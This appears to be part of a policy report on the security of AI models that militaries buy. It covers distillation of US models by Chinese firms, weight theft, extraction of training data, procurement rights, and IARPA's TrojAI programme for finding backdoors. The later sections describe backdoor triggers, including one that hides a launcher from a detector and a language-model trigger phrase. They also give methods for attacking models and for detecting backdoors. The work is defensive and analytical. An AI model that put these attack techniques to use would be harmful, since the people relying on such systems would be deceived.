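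Some evidence comes from outside the US companies and agencies. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026), a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group, describes a test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. These answers are consistent with distillation, but transcripts of American chatbots are common on the web, and a model could learn to give such answers from them.

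China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also apply to Chinese models (National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*). Four of the named companies did not immediately respond to reporters (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)), though Moonshot had earlier denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. The ministry is right that distillation is common practice, but that does not address the specific charge of using false accounts and breaking terms of service. Neither side has published the records that would settle the dispute.

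### How much of a rival's progress distillation explains

The most complete argument for a large effect is based on volume. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who estimates that the 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. CNAS compares the two estimates and concludes that even a third of Lambert's total would be larger "by orders of magnitude".

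The arithmetic is less impressive. A third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset, but the three companies did not take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, that is roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the dataset. The volume argument is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges.

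CNAS also argues that these companies would not have spent so much on distillation if it didn't work. Their spending is reasonable evidence that they found it useful, but it doesn't show that the gain was large, since a company would also pay for a modest saving. Measuring the gain would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS concedes that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars required.

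Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, accepts that Chinese companies benefit from distilling American models, but thinks this is probably not the main reason they keep up. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. She told the Senate that distillation can replace or shorten some stages of training but cannot steal a whole model. Stealing the weights file would give the thief the whole model, but that is a separate problem. Cheung, whose article is otherwise highly critical, calls the role of distillation "not decisive". According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memorandum from April 2026 also concluded that distilled models do not match the full abilities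 of the originals.

The timing of China's progress is hard to reconcile with the agencies' view that distillation is the core of Chinese development. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign, the earliest they describe, from "at least late 2024", after most of the period in which China caught up. This is only a rough check, because the values are read off a chart and earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. Still, Toner's more modest estimate fits the public evidence better.

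### What an adversary's military could gain

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that the US military could lose its lead if rivals can quickly copy the abilities of new commercial models. The Department of Defense builds specialised systems on these models, and a rival could copy a model's abilities while the department is still connecting the model to its own data and testing it. Keeping the military's copy on a classified network does not prevent this, since the rival queries the public version.

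The argument depends on whether the department can put a model into service before rivals catch up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If the department needs a year, a rival will have something similar by then whether it distilled or not. Elbaum proposes giving the military exclusive access before public release, and notes that a recent executive order allows federal access up to 30 days early. That would extend the seven-month lead by about a month. He acknowledges that a better model is no advantage until forces can use it properly, and he offers no case in which a military lost its lead because of distillation.

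The evidence that Chinese military researchers distil models is firmer. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation published on 31 July, covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation. In one, researchers from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could summarise code inside military networks. Cheung adds that the researchers found no significant difference in quality between the two models' summaries. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that classifies social media posts.

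These tasks are fairly modest, and both American models are old. Cheung explains that Chinese military papers appear one to two years after the work, so they show the minimum the PLA can do now. The examples closest to combat are weaker evidence of copying. Military Times describes one project that shrank an image model to run on drones and another that put target recognition on tactical hardware at sea, but it does not say that either used an American model as the teacher. The developers could have shrunk their own models, which is ordinary engineering for small computers.

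Extraction may also benefit the PLA indirectly, through Chinese commercial models. The Decoder, summarising an earlier Reuters analysis, reports that several PLA procurement documents mention DeepSeek and one mentions Qwen. If some of those models' ability comes from Claude or GPT, the PLA benefits too, though how much is unknown. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, for example in cyberattacks. A military that trains its own models could leave out such safeguards anyway.

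An adversary can also use a copy to prepare attacks, because adversarial examples made against one model often work on another. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a stolen spam or malware filter would help an attacker get past the original. Cheung describes a project in which researchers from two PLA universities and an undisclosed PLA unit distilled several teacher models into a substitute, then built tools to attack it. He reads this as preparation for further distillation, but the paper's title, which translates as "Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation", suggests that the researchers may have wanted to rehearse attacks on the substitute. Cheung does not say whether any of the teacher models was a Western military system.

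The PLA appears to worry about the same thing happening to its own models. Military Times reported that researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University published a paper in January 2026 on the threat of distillation by outsiders and proposed ways to hide information that a model's answers would otherwise reveal.

### Defences and who pays for them

Vendors mostly rely on monitoring accounts. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts, often from coordinated accounts, that concentrate on abilities useful for training another model. Many honest customers also send large batches of similar prompts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says detection is technically difficult because each of the common querying methods also has harmless uses.

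When offenders are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose that 1,000 of a vendor's million accounts are distilling its model, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 offenders and 9,990 honest customers, so 92% of the flagged accounts are innocent. A contractor testing a model for the military could easily be one of them, since a thorough test also consists of thousands of similar prompts. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because someone has to examine the traffic. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. This protects customers who ask sensitive questions, but it makes misuse harder for the model's developer to spot.

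A vendor can instead give less detailed answers, for example by rounding the confidence values. But if the filter in the earlier example reported whole percentages (27%, 73% and 18%), the attacker would still calculate weights of 1.99, −0.52 and −0.99, close to the true 2, −0.5 and −1. Removing the confidence values altogether works better. Without them, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model, though their copies still matched more than 99% of the originals' answers. Removing the values also makes the vehicle detector less useful to the analyst, who uses them to decide which boxes to check by eye.

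For language models, the equivalent is to hide the reasoning. Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). An officer who wants to know why the report assistant left out a district can then read only the summary.

Altering the answers is the vendor defence that poses the greatest risk to honest customers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly change their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. A developer who trains on the altered answers is training on poisoned examples. With the detector above, 9,990 honest customers would also receive altered answers, and the changes are meant to be hard to notice. A military contractor with permission to distil a vendor's model into a small one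 for drones could unknowingly build the errors into a fielded system. A buyer could reasonably ask the vendor to block suspicious accounts openly instead.

A watermark is a statistical pattern added to a model's output. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens. If 550 tokens out of 1,000 are favoured, the excess is 3.2 standard deviations, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 texts. The same share in a 100-token text would happen by chance nearly one time in five, so short answers are hard to identify. Cheung cites research showing that the watermark can carry over into a student model trained on the text, and reports the US Treasury Secretary's claim that the government has found American watermarks in many Chinese models.

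A watermark can provide evidence that a model was copied, but it can't prevent the copying. That evidence is weaker if the student model learned from public web pages that happened to contain watermarked text. Honest users usually notice little effect on ordinary prose. In computer code or a grid reference, often only one token is correct, so the model has to leave out the watermark or risk a mistake.

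### Recovering the training data

The training data may be more sensitive than the model, particularly when a contractor has fine-tuned the model on patrol reports or drone footage. An attacker can use membership inference to test whether a particular record was in the training data, or data extraction to get the model to reproduce a record the attacker has never seen.

Both are possible because training reduces the error on the examples it uses, and often reduces it further on those than on similar new ones. The attacker therefore measures the model's error on a candidate record x, with y as the right answer. Some records are easy for any model, so it helps to subtract the error from the error of a reference model that never saw the private data:

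score = L(f(x; w₀), y) − L(f(x; w), y)

Here w stands for the fine-tuned model's weights and w₀ for the reference model's. A high score suggests that the record was in the fine-tuning data. If a contractor adapted an open-weight model, the attacker can download the original and use it as the reference.

Such a test is better at confirming a suspicion than at searching. Suppose it flags 30% of the records that were in the data and 1% of those that were not. If the attacker tries thousands of guesses and only one in 1,000 is right, about 3% of the flagged records will have been in the data. If the attacker already thinks a record has an even chance of having been in the data, a flag raises that chance to 97%. An enemy who has intercepted a message and suspects that it reached the other side's intelligence staff is closer to the second case. The attacker also needs the record itself, or something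 very close to it. Testing a tourist's photograph of a missile site would reveal little about whether a drone had photographed the same place.

To extract training data, an attacker might give the report assistant the opening words of a standard patrol report and see how it continues. The risk is highest for text that appears many times in the data, and fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. A fluent continuation may not come from the training data, so the attacker needs some way to check it.

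Other kinds of model leak more directly. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, copying a model on Amazon's service also revealed summary statistics about its private training data. Kernel logistic regression models, which include training examples, revealed a good deal about individual records. Tramèr and colleagues also noted that many attacks on training data work better with white-box access, so extracting a model can be a first step towards extracting its data. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may get that access without sending a query if the detector's weights are stored on board unencrypted. The experiments used public datasets as stand-ins for private ones, so they give little indication of how much a military model would leak.

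A developer can limit the leak with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record affects the result much. For any set S of possible models, and for datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, it guarantees that

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of outside records can correctly flag at most 2.7% of training records, a factor of e. But the guarantee covers one record at a time. If ten frames show the same launcher, the factor for all ten together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too large to guarantee any useful privacy. The added noise also tends to reduce accuracy most on rare examples, which for a vehicle detector may be the launchers.

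A simpler precaution for the report assistant is to leave secret reports out of fine-tuning and keep them in the searchable store, where the search function can check each officer's clearance before it retrieves a document. Once the model has been trained on a report, no such check is possible, so anyone allowed to query the model should be cleared for all its training data.

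## What vendor secrecy protects and what it keeps from the buyer

Vendors of closed models seldom show customers the weights, the training data, the training methods or the full results of their own tests. They argue that disclosure would let competitors copy the product and enemies attack it. Yet many of the attacks described so far need none of this material. Someone who plants poisoned text doesn't need to see the rest of the corpus, and the ETH Zurich team fooled commercial models without having their weights. Secrecy makes some attacks slower or more expensive, but it also limits what the buyer can check.

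### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers in a French military journal. One rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and people change sides, so a design that many people handle will probably leak. A key is short and random, and its users can replace it as soon as they suspect a leak.

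A cipher turns a message m into a coded text c using a key k:

c = E(k, m)

A model's answer f(x; w) has the same form, with the weights w in place of the key. But keeping only the weights secret protects a model less well than keeping only the key secret protects a cipher. A model's answers are useful only because they reflect what is in w, whereas a good cipher's output c reveals practically nothing about k. An attacker also doesn't need an exact copy of the model. One that behaves 90% like the original is a good substitute for it and a good place to rehearse attacks, while a key that is 90% right is useless for reading messages. New weights are also expensive. RAND (2024), a report from the American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

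The vendor has to protect the weights because they are its product, but it exposes them slightly every time it serves a customer. Kerckhoffs's advice to assume the enemy has the system still applies to testing. A buyer who tests the vehicle detector only against attackers without the weights learns how well it resists attack while the weights stay secret. That result no longer applies once an enemy recovers a drone with the weights on board.

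### Which secrets hinder an adversary

RAND considers a model's weights easier to guard than its architecture or training data. An engineer can remember the architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial brokers, where others can get them too. Few people need to read the weights in full, so a company can keep them behind software that answers queries but does not allow bulk copying.

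The largest models are also harder to steal because of their size. They take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a connection of 10 megabits per second takes about nine days, which gives the company time to notice. The vehicle detector's 50 million weights, at four bytes each, come to only 200 megabytes, which a thief could send over the same connection in under three minutes.

Training methods are harder to contain. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists, who worried most about employees who talk too freely at conferences or social events and those whom a foreign intelligence service bribes or recruits. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a phone call. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power and engineers to apply it, and it loses its value once others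 discover it independently, which may take weeks or years depending on the idea.

| What the vendor keeps secret | Effect on an adversary | What the buyer cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Prevents direct use of the model and exact calculation of attacks until someone steals them. Does not prevent attacks built on a similar model. | Inspect the model for backdoors, or retrain it |
| Training data | Hardly affects someone who has already planted poison. Makes private records harder to find. | Trace an image or document to its source after a warning |
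| Training methods | Delays a rival who has the resources to use them | Judge which stages of training a backdoor would have had to survive |
| Test results | Little effect if the adversary can test a public version | Learn where the model fails without repeating the vendor's work |

A vendor has good reason not to publish a list of specific failures it has not yet fixed, because the list would help an attacker. That is a weak argument for withholding the list from a military customer that agrees to keep it confidential.

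### How thieves could take the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software, stealing a password or finding a less well-guarded copy. Others involve bribing an employee, getting an agent hired, compromising a supplier or planting a device, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a machine. The list also includes model extraction and distillation, although the experts were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific methods were. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

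RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. The table lists these levels with the resources RAND assumes each attacker has, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
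| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million. Insiders have less money but much more access. |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A military's adversaries include states, so SL3 is probably not enough. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. At SL3, a company restricts who can reach the weights, watches for insiders and limits the number of queries from one account. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A limit of 1 megabit per second would lengthen the nine-day theft to about three months.

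Little public evidence shows which security levels vendors have reached. RAND's 2024 report grades no company and describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Their levels concern training methods, with weight security as a foundation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a stricter security standard that covered attacks by criminal groups but not by state programmes aimed specifically at the company. That standard is closer to SL3 than to SL4. A vendor may have stronger defences than it discloses, but a buyer who needs protection against a foreign intelligence service would have to ask for evidence.

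The levels also measure only protection against theft. RAND leaves out data poisoning and attacks on a model's integrity, so a vendor could reach a high level even if its model contained a backdoor.

### What trade secret law forbids and permits

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights on a guarded server would very likely qualify. The act forbids acquiring them through theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy, but it does not forbid independent discovery or reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive similarly allows people to study and test a product they hold lawfully, unless they have a legal duty not to.

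This leaves the legal status of distillation uncertain. A customer who opens an account honestly and studies the model's answers is doing something close to reverse engineering, and the vendor's better claim is probably breach of the terms of service. Opening thousands of accounts under false names, as Anthropic alleges the Chinese companies did, looks more like misrepresentation. Even then, the vendor would have to persuade a court that the answers it sold to the public contained a secret.

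The law offers little recourse against a foreign state. Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits in US courts, with exceptions that include some commercial activity, and a foreign army has no reason to obey a US injunction. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit, but prosecutors can seldom try a thief who stays abroad, and a conviction would not make stolen model weights secret again. The law is more useful against a company that has assets or customers in the United States.

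A vendor can show its trade secrets to a military customer without losing legal protection, provided the customer has a duty to keep them confidential. US federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without authority can face prosecution. A vendor may still reasonably worry that every additional reader adds an opportunity for theft. It could reduce that risk and still inform the buyer by letting cleared inspectors examine the weights on its own premises.

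### What a US military buyer gets by default

US military purchases generally follow the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Under its section *227.7202-1 Policy*, the Defense Department buys commercial software on the licence that the vendor normally offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. The department may not require a vendor to hand over technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public, except information about certain modifications.

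DFARS's *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation* gives the government only the rights in the vendor's licence. If the government needs more, it has to negotiate for them, and the contract or an addendum must list what it gets. If the public licence for the report assistant's language model gives no right to see the weights or training data, the department has no such right unless it negotiates one. The provisions mention software and documentation but not weights, so a careful buyer would name the weights in the contract.

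*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a 2026 legal analysis by Trope, notes that the department increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, which DFARS does not govern. These give both sides more freedom to write their own terms, but the buyer still gets only what it negotiates.

The *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), which the Department of Defense published in the spring, advises buyers on what to ask for. A supplement on AI followed in August. The guidebook creates no new law or regulation, as *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* notes. The AI supplement advises programmes that plan to retrain a model to work out how they will secure rights to its weights, training data and supporting documents. It also warns that buying AI as a service may complicate this.

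Trope counts nine references to retraining in the 15-page supplement and criticises it for leaving open who would do the retraining. His main concern is that a military could retrain a model for uses its developer had ruled out. The buyer may also need retraining for security, to remove a backdoor or make a detector more resistant to camouflage. If only the vendor can retrain the model, the buyer has to wait for the vendor to agree that there is a problem.

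The department has made this mistake with aircraft. Trope quotes a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, on weapons including the C-17 transport and the F-22 fighter. The armed services had not secured the technical data they needed to maintain some of these systems and had to change their plans. When the services later asked for the data, some suppliers refused. The auditors advised settling such rights early, when the department has the most leverage. For an AI system, that means asking for access to the weights, a description of the training data and the vendor's test results before choosing the vendor. The buyer should also secure permission for an outside laboratory to examine this material if its own staff lack the skills.

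### Closed, open-weight and military-only models

A closed commercial model is often the most capable one available, and a large vendor can usually spend more on security than a small defence contractor. The vendor also sees attacks on many customers and can fix a weakness for all of them at once. An adversary without the weights cannot retrain the model to remove its safeguards. These are substantial advantages for the report assistant, which must handle many subjects and languages. But they depend on the vendor preventing theft of the weights, which the buyer usually cannot verify, and an adversary who stole them could inspect what the buyer has never been allowed to see.

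The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for open-weight models in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, which predates the 2025 contracts. A military can run these models on its own computers without certifying the original developer, and different contractors can compete to maintain them. Testers often need the weights to find out why a model failed, and CSIS doubts that closed developers would give other companies access to theirs for this work. It compares the problem to the Army's purchase of a new assault aircraft, in which the Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower and chose a vendor that offered full technical data. Open-weight models also help buyers who prefer a closed model, because a credible alternative strengthens their position in negotiations.

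Public scrutiny may also reveal vulnerabilities, as CSIS hopes, but an adversary can study the same weights without opening an account that anyone could monitor, and it has no duty to report what it finds. The buyer can at least test its system against a simulated attacker who knows as much about the base model as a real one would.

Khlaaf and colleagues favour separating military models from commercial ones mainly because of traceability, the practice of documenting every component and change during development. Safety-critical systems normally require it, but commercial models cannot meet that requirement when nobody can identify all their data sources or the people who labelled and graded the data. Khlaaf and colleagues say only that separation "may be necessary", and ask governments to assess whether military models can be built without commercial sources and whether they would be more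 accurate. They go too far in suggesting that extraction makes it futile to keep weights secret, because the attack they cite on commercial language models recovered only the last layer.

The table compares how the main attacks would work against each kind of model.

| Attack | Closed commercial model | Adapted open-weight model | Military-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Buyer relies on the vendor's filters | Buyer can inspect the weights but rarely the original data | Same risk if trained on the web, less if trained on the military's own data |
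| Tampering before delivery | Buyer can check a signed copy, but not a model behind an API | Buyer can compare the base model with the public release | Fewer companies handle the model, but insiders remain a risk |
| Adversarial examples and prompt injection | Adversary rehearses on the public version | Adversary rehearses on the exact base model, without query limits | Adversary has to rehearse on less similar models |
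| Copying or theft | Adversary can query the public version, and one theft may affect every customer | Only the fine-tuned weights are still secret | Adversary needs access to a military system |

A military-only model looks realistic for the vehicle detector. The detector is small, and a military with enough drone footage could train it mostly on images of known origin, although the enemy could still stage some of the scenes.

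The report assistant is a much harder case. A language model needs enormous amounts of text. Most of the available text comes from the web, and a military could trace its sources no better than a vendor can. A model trained only on traceable documents would probably be considerably worse at its job. Training is also expensive. The reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, is close to the $200 million ceiling on each of the department's 2025 awards. The United States could afford to train such a model, but many smaller militaries could not, and would have to choose between a closed model they can't inspect and an open-weight one that their adversaries can download.

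## Inspecting a delivered model for backdoors

A buyer who receives a model's weights can search them for a backdoor without seeing the training data or knowing the trigger. The largest public test of this idea is probably TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. TrojAI began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. The programme studied how a buyer can decide whether to accept a model that another company has built.

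### How TrojAI tested detectors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to identify the backdoored ones. In the first rounds, the models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the trigger was a coloured polygon. Later rounds covered text, object detection, malware detection, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error, here to cross a grid without stepping in lava) and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

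Some triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others tinted the whole image. In the object-detection rounds, some made the model stop drawing a box around the marked object. An enemy could use a trigger like this to hide a launcher from a vehicle detector.

Teams could download labelled training models for each round, but NIST kept the test models hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on a machine with no network connection, so nobody could study the hidden models by hand. NIST also held back a third set of models to catch teams that had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. In some later rounds, NIST released only one clean and one backdoored model for training, which is closer to a real buyer's position.

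The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

The test conditions favoured the detectors somewhat. NIST tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, because detectors kept mistaking ordinary errors for backdoors. A commercial model may not meet the same standard. TrojAI also left out backdoors built into a model's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can find them by comparing the design with the published one.

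### Weight analysis

In weight analysis, testers look for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in a model's weights. To check the vehicle detector, a tester would first collect or train reference models of the same design, some clean and some backdoored. The tester then calculates summary figures for each layer of each model, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights. Finally, the tester trains a small classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones using combinations of these figures, and applies it to the delivered model.

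*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simpler version that uses the weights themselves. It selects the most informative weights and feeds them into a logistic model, like the small launcher filter described earlier. The logistic model learns from the reference models how heavily to count each weight. If all the models were derived from one public base model, the tester can first subtract the base's weights, leaving only the later changes.

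Each layer consists of small units called neurons. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every answer the same, which complicates the comparison. The tester can get round this by sorting the weights in each layer by size. For models trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. For one design fine-tuned from a shared base, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 because the weights' original positions carried useful information.

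Weight analysis is fast and needs no test images, but it requires white-box access. One team's program checked a round of malware detectors in about ten minutes. The main expense is training the reference models. A military could train a few hundred small vehicle detectors, but not a few hundred large language models. Larger models also give an attacker more room to spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. The method produces only a probability, which a vendor can easily dispute because there is no trigger to demonstrate.

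### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the tester picks a possible target label t and searches for a patch that turns many clean images into t. Write P for the patch's pattern and m for a mask that sets where it covers the image x. A common form of the search is

minimise over m and P: average of L(f((1 − m)x + mP; w), t) + λ × (size of m)

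The first term falls as the patch changes more images to label t. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets how heavily. The tester repeats the search for every label. A large enough patch can force almost any label, but a backdoor usually makes a much smaller patch sufficient, so the tester looks for a label whose patch is much smaller than those for the other labels.

The search requires clean images and white-box access to the model, because it follows the model's gradients. It does not strictly require reference models, although the teams used labelled ones to decide how small or effective a patch had to be to raise an alarm.

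Searching for a trigger takes far longer in an object detector, because the tester has to consider which object carries the trigger, which label it produces and which of many candidate boxes it affects. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts found that existing scanners, adapted to this job, took an average of 50 hours per model, while the round allowed ten minutes. The team's own program, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds because it dropped unpromising boxes early. The margin for error was small, because adversarial patches could fool clean models more than half the time, while the triggers that ODSCAN recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

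### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC that the teams' chapters list for each kind of method. The last column also includes some related techniques that examine a model's reactions to inputs without reconstructing a trigger. A dash means the chapters list no score.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
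| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds are the best guide to the vehicle detector. Both approaches did well in the first, which used one dataset and two architectures. The second mixed datasets and architectures, and the linear method's score fell from 0.96 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The best weight-analysis program scored 0.75, and ODSCAN scored 0.93. A detector built from several suppliers' parts and images looks more like those in the second round.

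The perfect score on language models means less than it appears to. The test set held 12 models. If six of them were clean, a scanner that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all six:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

The triggers were also easy to find. A model trained on the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". NIST later built models that answer a triggered question correctly and then advertise an invented product, in different words each time. The trigger-inversion chapter lists no score for that round. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores but still call large language models an unsolved security problem.

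### Why a good result may not carry over

NIST tested the backdoor detectors entered in its second, third and fourth rounds, all on traffic signs, on models from the other rounds. The task was the same in each round, but the models and triggers differed. One team's third-round detectors did well on third-round models, and some also did well on second-round models, but none did well on fourth-round models. Another team's fourth-round detectors did poorly on models from the second and third rounds.

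Detection methods are even harder to transfer to a different kind of model. Pixels can be adjusted by tiny amounts but words can't, so inversion for text has to search over probabilities of words instead. A method designed for a classifier, which returns one label, may not work on an object detector, which returns many boxes. Statistics from one architecture's layers may not apply to another's. The choice of method also depends on how the model was trained. Weight analysis suits models fine-tuned from a known base, while inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

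There was at least one exception. A team at the research institute SRI built a backdoor scanner for the lava task that measured how a model's choices and expected rewards shifted with small changes in its input. It scored 0.99 on the original grids and, without adjustment, 0.98 on grids with randomly placed lava. Backdoored models tended to overvalue dangerous squares whatever the trigger was. A vendor who claims a scan has cleared the vehicle detector should therefore be able to show how the scanner performs on similar detectors.

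### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A scanner can also find a small patch that changes a clean model's answers. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". The vehicle detector might learn one if most of the lorries in its training images had pale canvas roofs. An enemy could then disguise a launcher with a sheet of canvas.

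The Purdue team wrote Ex-Ray, a program that separates these cases from planted backdoors. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes the model label launchers as lorries. Ex-Ray first identifies the neurons that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. It looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be swapped between a launcher image and a lorry image so that the labels swap too. If the patch acts mainly on those neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

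The distinction between a planted backdoor and a natural trojan matters if the buyer wants to know whether someone sabotaged the model. It matters much less for deciding whether to use the model, because an enemy who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it just as well.

### What an alarm is worth

Natural trojans cause false alarms, and false alarms weigh heavily when real backdoors are rare. Take a hypothetical case in which 1% of delivered models have backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is then

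(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

In TrojAI's test sets, where about half the models had backdoors, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows what share of the models that militaries buy have backdoors.

The hypothetical scanner is also fairly good. ODSCAN's AUC of 0.93 in the harder round corresponds to catching about 67% of backdoors with 5% false alarms, if the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. A flagged model would then have about a 12% chance of being backdoored.

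An alarm should therefore lead to further checks before anyone rejects the model. A second alarm, from a scanner with the same error rates, would raise the 15% to about 77% if the two scanners' mistakes were independent, but a natural trojan could easily set off both. Trigger inversion makes further checks easier because the tester can paste the recovered patch onto new images and see how the model responds. A clean result gives some reassurance. In the 1% case, it lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 0.1%, assuming the attacker used the kind of backdoor on which the scanner's 90% detection rate was measured.

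### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a flagged model may waste an expensive purchase, so TrojAI added rounds on removing backdoors. NIST scored each repaired model by multiplying the share of the attack removed by the share of ordinary performance kept.

The best results for images came from an SRI method that corrects the model's internal signals as it runs. It cut the trigger's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96%. Deleting suspicious weights, a simpler approach, left the success rate at 24% and cut accuracy to 71%. But SRI had trained its correction on 288 similar networks, half of them backdoored, and few buyers would have such a collection.

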